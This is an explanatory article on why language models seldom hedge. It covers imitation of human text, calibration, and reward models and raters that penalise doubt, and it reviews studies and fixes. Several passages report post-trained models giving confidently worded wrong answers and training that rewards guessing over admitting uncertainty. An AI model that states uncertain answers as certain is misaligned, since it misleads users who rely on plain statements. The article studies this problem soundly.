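Other researchers have found that models can learn which sources to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that used two meaningless strings of letters as labels. In the first stage of training, statements with one label always agreed with other facts in the training text, and statements with the other never did. In the second stage, the model saw new statements with each label but no other text to check them against. It later relied more on the new statements that had the reliable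 label.

The effect was small but statistically significant. It was stronger in larger models and weaker when the labels were less reliable. One puzzling result is that, when the model had to name the person behind an alias, it did better on statements with a completely new label than on those with the reliable one.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model many examples in which the label predicted whether a statement was true. Nothing in the documents by Slocum and colleagues showed that famous institutions were more reliable than invented ones. A model could learn to treat "may" as such a label if hedged claims in its training text were wrong more often than plain ones. In professional text, the link between hedging and error is probably weak, since writers also hedge out of politeness or habit, and the plain statements in an exam question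 are true only of an invented patient.

A better experiment would train one copy of a model on documents that state every claim about a drug plainly, and another copy on the same documents with "may" or "probably" added to those claims. Researchers could then ask both copies about the drug and about other subjects, and count the hedges in their answers. If the second copy hedged only its answers about the drug, it would have learned to attach doubt to particular claims. If it hedged its answers on every subject, it would have learned a general style of writing.

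Some evidence from finetuning, in which a model is trained further on a smaller set of examples, suggests that models do copy the form of an answer when they lack the knowledge to give a good one. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that models' errors on unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in the finetuning data. If those responses are confident guesses, the model learns to guess, and if they are "I don't know", it can learn to write that instead. In this case, the model is imitating a developer's examples rather than professional text such as a medical journal.

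### Copied hedges and the model's own doubt

A model that copied hedges perfectly could still hedge too little, because it may have less information than the people who wrote them.

Suppose specialists consider 100 facts about a rare disease settled. Textbook authors rightly state all 100 without hedging. A model that has seen each fact only a few times might get 60 right and 40 wrong. If it copies the textbooks' style, it will also state all 100 without hedging, so its hedge rate will match the textbooks' even though 40 of its statements are wrong.

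Pretraining does little to stop a model from copying the certainty of its source text. To predict a textbook well, a model has to predict the words of an author who knew the answer. "I'm not sure" would be a poor prediction even when the model is uncertain what comes next, because the textbook doesn't contain those words. An uncertain model instead spreads its probability over several answers, each stated without hedging.

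The spread of a model's answers can indicate how likely each one is to be right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated when researchers ask the same open-ended question many times and group the answers by meaning. If 70% of a model's answers name the same city, that city is right about 70% of the time. The paper links this to the goal of pretraining, which is to predict text. A model that regularly gave its most common answer too much probability could predict text better by giving it a little less, so training tends to remove the error.

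A base model can therefore assign sensible probabilities to its answers without expressing any doubt in words. Suppose it completes the question about the man with weak legs 100 times and writes "B" 70 times and other letters 30 times. If B is right in about 70% of such cases, the model is well calibrated. But each answer is a single letter without a hedge, so a person who asks only once can't see how uncertain the model is.

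Imitation could best explain a confident answer if the model copies the format of a multiple-choice answer key, which leaves no room for doubt, and its uncertainty affects only which letter it picks. This doesn't explain why an assistant would give the same unhedged answer every time, because an uncertain model would sometimes pick another letter.

Models seem to connect some hedge words with doubt. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) measured models' confidence in factual statements by the probability they gave to the wording. Adding "possibly" to the statements brought this confidence closer to the models' actual accuracy, and did so more consistently than adding phrases such as "I'm 0% confident". The paper suggests that models interpret the numerical phrases less reliably because those phrases are rarer in training text.

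But "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two post-trained Gemma models, although the word should increase it. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3 answered less accurately after boosters, which express certainty, than after hedges.

Researchers could test whether a base model's hedges reflect its own uncertainty by having it write many medical answers in the style of a journal article, then checking whether the hedged claims are wrong more often than the unhedged ones. They would need to compare facts that doctors consider equally settled but that appear at different rates in the training text. If the model hedged the rarer facts more, its wording would reflect its own uncertainty as well as how doctors usually write.

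## What does post-training do to hedges?

Preference training, the part of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer, seems to teach models to leave out hedges. In a 2023 test on exam-style questions, base models used more hedges than boosters, and preference-trained models did the reverse. The raters behind this training chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones but did not favour boosters, and training can amplify a slight preference. It is unclear whether post-training removes hedges or makes models consistently use an unhedged style they had already learned in pretraining.

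### Nine models and 284 questions

The best-known evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou, Jena Hwang, Xiang Ren and Maarten Sap. They gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, 284 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a test whose 57 subjects include professional law and medicine. With about five questions per subject, the sample is too small to show whether models hedge differently in law or medicine.

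They asked each question with 49 different prompts. One contained only the question, and 5% of the answers to it had an epistemic marker. In eight others, they asked the model to explain its reasoning, and the share rose to 16%. In the remaining 40, they asked it to express its certainty or uncertainty, and the share rose to 65%. So even in 2023, before medical disclaimers had almost vanished, someone who simply asked a question nearly always got an answer without an epistemic marker.

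Across the 48 longer prompts, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. Most of the other marked answers presumably had in-between phrases such as "I'm fairly confident". About 47% of the boosted answers were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged ones. Random guessing would get 75% wrong. The markers were therefore somewhat informative, but a model that writes "I'm certain" should be right far more than 53% of the time.

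Six of the nine models used significantly more boosters than hedges. Claude 2 was more balanced, and two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges.

The error rates are out of date. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o about 7,500 MMLU questions, with worked examples of how to mark an answer as certain or uncertain. In English, 11% of the answers it marked as certain were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figure was 38%.

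### Before and after preference training

To find out where the boosters came from, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave the same prompts to earlier versions of some models. They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: the base model, one further trained on example answers, and one that had then been through preference training as well. The first two produced more hedges than boosters, but the preference-trained version produced more boosters. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way.

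This suggests that preference training caused the change, but the evidence specific to that stage comes only from GPT-3. The chat versions of Llama 2 had gone through both kinds of post-training, so either could have caused it.

The comparison also concerns the balance between hedges and boosters, which can shift without hedges becoming rarer. Reinhart and colleagues found that, when continuing human texts, assistants used words like "may", "might" and "seem" more often than base models did. Post-training evidently doesn't remove every kind of hedge in every kind of writing.

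The exam format also makes a base model's hedges hard to interpret. Few human texts contain an exam question followed by a request to express certainty, so the model might hedge only because the prompt contains words like "hedge" and "uncertainty". Its hedges on exam questions don't show how it would answer a patient's message or continue a medical article.

Researchers can now repeat the comparison more carefully, because some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used four such series, including Olmo 3, to test how models respond when a user ends a question with "right?" or "maybe?". None of the base models showed a "confidence gap" in their responses, but all four finished models showed one of 10 to 28 points. Post-training can therefore change how a model responds to signs of certainty in a user's wording. Nobody seems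 to have published a count of hedges in the models' own answers at each stage.

### How a reward model learns to penalise doubt

Preference training usually works in three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on many of these choices. It learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one.
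3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

If raters choose hedged answers less often, the reward model can learn to score hedges lower. This may happen even if the raters had other reasons for their choices, because the training data records which answer they picked but not why.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested this on a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions like "What is the capital of Palau?" with 30 common answer openings, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

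They then looked for the cause in four sets of preference data behind the reward model:

| Texts that contain | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| A booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Boosters were slightly more common in the rejected texts than in the chosen ones, the opposite of what would be expected if raters preferred certainty. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues conclude that raters were biased against doubt, not in favour of certainty.

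A model that learned from these raters would write plain statements, as the nine models did when given only a question, whereas one trained on raters who loved certainty would write "definitely" all the time. If a prompt then required a marker, a booster would lower the first model's rating less than a hedge would, which could explain why most of the nine preferred boosters.

Hedges were about 12% more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones, and boosters were about 8% more common. These figures are also consistent with raters mildly disliking markers of any kind, and hedges a little more than boosters.

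It is also uncertain whether the hedges themselves put raters off. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic method to find the features that separate chosen from rejected answers, after controlling for length. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to win. This feature covers both hedged answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it's probably viral", and answers that avoid the question altogether, so raters may have been rejecting evasion rather than words like "probably".

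Other datasets gave different results. In data from Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer was 8 points more likely to win. In PRISM, where many conversations were about contested subjects such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definite opinions were 8 points less likely to win. A developer's choice of preference data could make a model hedge more or less. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results may not apply to a question about a drug dose.

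### How a small preference grows

Even a gap of half a percentage point in the data can change how a model writes. When raters are almost evenly split, preference training still favours whichever answer scores higher, instead of reproducing that split.

Suppose that 55% of raters prefer a plain answer to the same answer with a hedge. Reward models commonly use this formula:

> Chance that raters prefer the plain answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

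The gap is the difference between the two scores. For a 55% chance, it has to be about 0.2. In a common form of preference training, a penalty, β, keeps the model close to its starting point. If training reaches its optimum and the two answers are the only options, then:

> New odds of a hedged answer = old odds × e^(−gap ÷ β)

A model that hedged half its answers before training would end up here:

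| Penalty (β) | Hedged answers before | Hedged answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (strong) | 50% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 12% |
| 0.05 (weak) | 50% | 2% |

With a weak penalty, the hedges almost disappear, even though 45% of raters preferred them. These numbers are invented, and real training seldom reaches the optimum, but the example shows how a slight preference against hedges could produce the near-total absence of hedges that users see.

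The reward model can also exaggerate the preference before this happens. OpenAssistant's reward model scored plain openings 5.9 higher than hedged ones. By the formula above, that gap would correspond to raters choosing the plain answer 99.7% of the time, but in the training data they favoured plain texts only slightly. The comparison is rough because the reward model scored short openings about capital cities, while the raters compared whole texts.

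### Do newer reward models still penalise hedges?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the top model on a standard ranking of reward models. It used questions from four sets, including MMLU, and compared the phrasing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

One paper argues that a reward model should score unhedged correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and unhedged wrong answers. All five models broke this order by scoring unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the models' accuracy in picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average.

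Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the penalty. They fed each reward model hedged and plain versions of the same answers and averaged the difference in its internal activations, the numbers it computes before giving a score. The result was a direction corresponding to hedging, which they subtracted from the activations for new answers. The corrected models tended to score a plain answer higher if they had ranked the options correctly and a hedged one higher if they hadn't. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

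This is good evidence that newer reward models still penalize at least one strongly worded hedge. But Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with either the original or the corrected reward models, so the effect on an assistant's answers is unknown.

Developers also use ordinary language models as raters, and those can have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked five models to mark answers as right or wrong against a reference. Most marked down answers with boosters, and those with hedges even more. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 48% when they had a hedge. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the rate fell only from 95% to 92%.

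People who did the same marking showed no such bias. This is consistent with the preference data, because these people were checking facts, while the raters were choosing the answer they liked better. The difference suggests that clearer instructions to raters could reduce the penalty on hedges.

### Readers treat plain statements as certain

If preference training mostly produces plain statements, its effect on users depends on how users interpret those statements. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the beginning of an AI agent's answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer themselves. They relied on it 86% of the time when the opening was plain, 89% when it was boosted and 10% when it was hedged.

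In a follow-up with bilingual speakers, Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on plain answers even more than on answers with boosters such as "certainly". A model that never uses boosters can therefore mislead people about as much as one that uses them in every answer.

The 10% figure for hedges probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary "may" or "probably". Many of the hedged openings expressed strong doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which people relied on 4% of the time, compared with 64% for "I believe it's". Participants also saw only the opening, without an answer, so they had little else to base their decision on.

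In a longer version of the game, people answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. During the first 20 questions, Marvin gave one group five wrong answers with boosters and another group five right answers with hedges. In the last 30, it used boosters only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones. People who had seen the overconfident wrong answers made the correct choice in 86% of these later rounds, compared with 98% for those who had seen the hedged right answers.

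### Training on answers that a program can check

Many newer models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Typically, the model attempts a maths problem and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. The model gets 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't.

No rater reads the wording, so "B" and "probably B" could get the same score. Declining to answer earns nothing, while a random guess among four options earns a point a quarter of the time. This kind of training should therefore discourage "I don't know" without directly discouraging "probably".

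Post-training also seems to add little new wording. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait", which models often write in their reasoning before they reconsider a step. It covers 18 training runs whose base models almost never used the word. Accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 43 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens.

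Most models picked up the word "wait" from text. In Olmo 3, its rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during midtraining, which included examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.7. One model trained on a different set of reasoning examples seldom wrote "wait" and began many sentences with "perhaps".

Some researchers count "wait" as a sign of doubt, though it isn't a hedge and appears in the model's reasoning rather than in its answer. A model could write "wait" and "perhaps" dozens of times while working on a problem and then state its conclusion without hedging, so someone who reads only the answer would miss the doubt.

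### Removing hedges or choosing a style

A base model can answer a medical question in the style of a forum reply, a textbook or an answer key. Post-training could make the model less likely to write "may" in all three styles, or it could leave the styles unchanged and make the model use the answer-key style in nearly every chat. Either change would produce the same unhedged answers.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Echo Chamber* that a model can settle on one style during reinforcement learning. They trained small models from scratch on maths text that included several sets of worked solutions, some in program code and some in ordinary English, then rewarded the models only for correct answers. The models quickly began to write almost all their solutions in the format of a single set.

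During post-training, models usually settled on the most accurate format, even if it hadn't been the most common. One model started with 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, and switched almost entirely to the second. The result also depended on the pretraining text. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model settled on that one instead, and its accuracy fell.

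These were maths solutions by models with at most a billion parameters, and a program assigned the rewards. Nobody knows whether preference training selects an unhedged style for medical answers in the same way. If it does, the imitation hypothesis is partly right, because models would learn the style from human text before post-training selected it.

Some results suggest that post-trained models keep other styles. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o add markers to its answers, hedges made up 59% of the markers in Japanese, while boosters made up 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English. This broadly matches how people write those languages, but the examples in the prompts used phrases from native speakers, which may have caused some of the difference. TracVC, a method that traces stated confidence to training text, likewise found that post-training seldom reversed the balance set in pretraining.

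Post-training also makes models' output less varied, which could explain why an assistant so often gives the same answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the range of likely continuations when OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on example answers narrowed this range most (by 42%, compared with 21% for preference training), but in the 13-billion-parameter model, preference training had the larger effect (26%, compared with 15%).

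*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested models on 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned. Base models were highly confident in a wrong answer on at most 0.5% of the questions, but such errors became far more common after post-training.

To test whether post-training removes hedges or only selects a style, researchers could have a base model and its post-trained version each continue the discussion section of a medical article and answer a patient's message. If post-training only selects a style, the two versions should hedge about equally in the article but differently in the reply.

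### Putting hedges back

Developers can also train a model to hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that asks a model the same question many times. If most of the answers agree, the method adds a phrase that people take to mean high confidence, and if they conflict, it adds a weaker one. It then trains the model on the hedged answers. Like Liu and Cohan's measure, this method treats the model as confident when it repeats the same mistake every time.

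Another approach edits the model's answers without changing the model. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, first estimate how confident an answer sounds, then correct the estimate using questions whose answers they know. Suppose "The rash is viral" sounds 95% certain, but answers that sound this certain are right only 70% of the time. The system looks up hedges that sound about 70% certain, and a second model uses them to rewrite the answer, perhaps as "The rash is probably viral".

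In tests on five models, the rewriting reduced the mismatch between how confident answers sounded and how often they were right by up to 58%. The largest reduction was on questions similar to those used for the correction. Language models, not people, rated how confident the answers sounded. The tests used general questions from sets such as MMLU, so a version for patients or investors would need its own set of questions with known answers.

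Sometimes an instruction is enough to make a model hedge in the right places, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4 in tests by Tao and colleagues. Post-training had evidently not destroyed that model's ability to do so.

Rewarding hedges risks teaching a model to hedge everything, which would make it hard to prove wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalizes excessive hedging to prevent this. Each caption gets an allowance of hedges that grows with its length, and every hedge beyond it cuts the reward by about 10%. Five extra hedges cut it by 39%. A similar rule for medical answers would need a larger allowance for questions on which doctors disagree.

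Readers may also stop noticing hedges that appear too often. The bilingual participants in the study by Rathi and colleagues were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedges are common, than in English.
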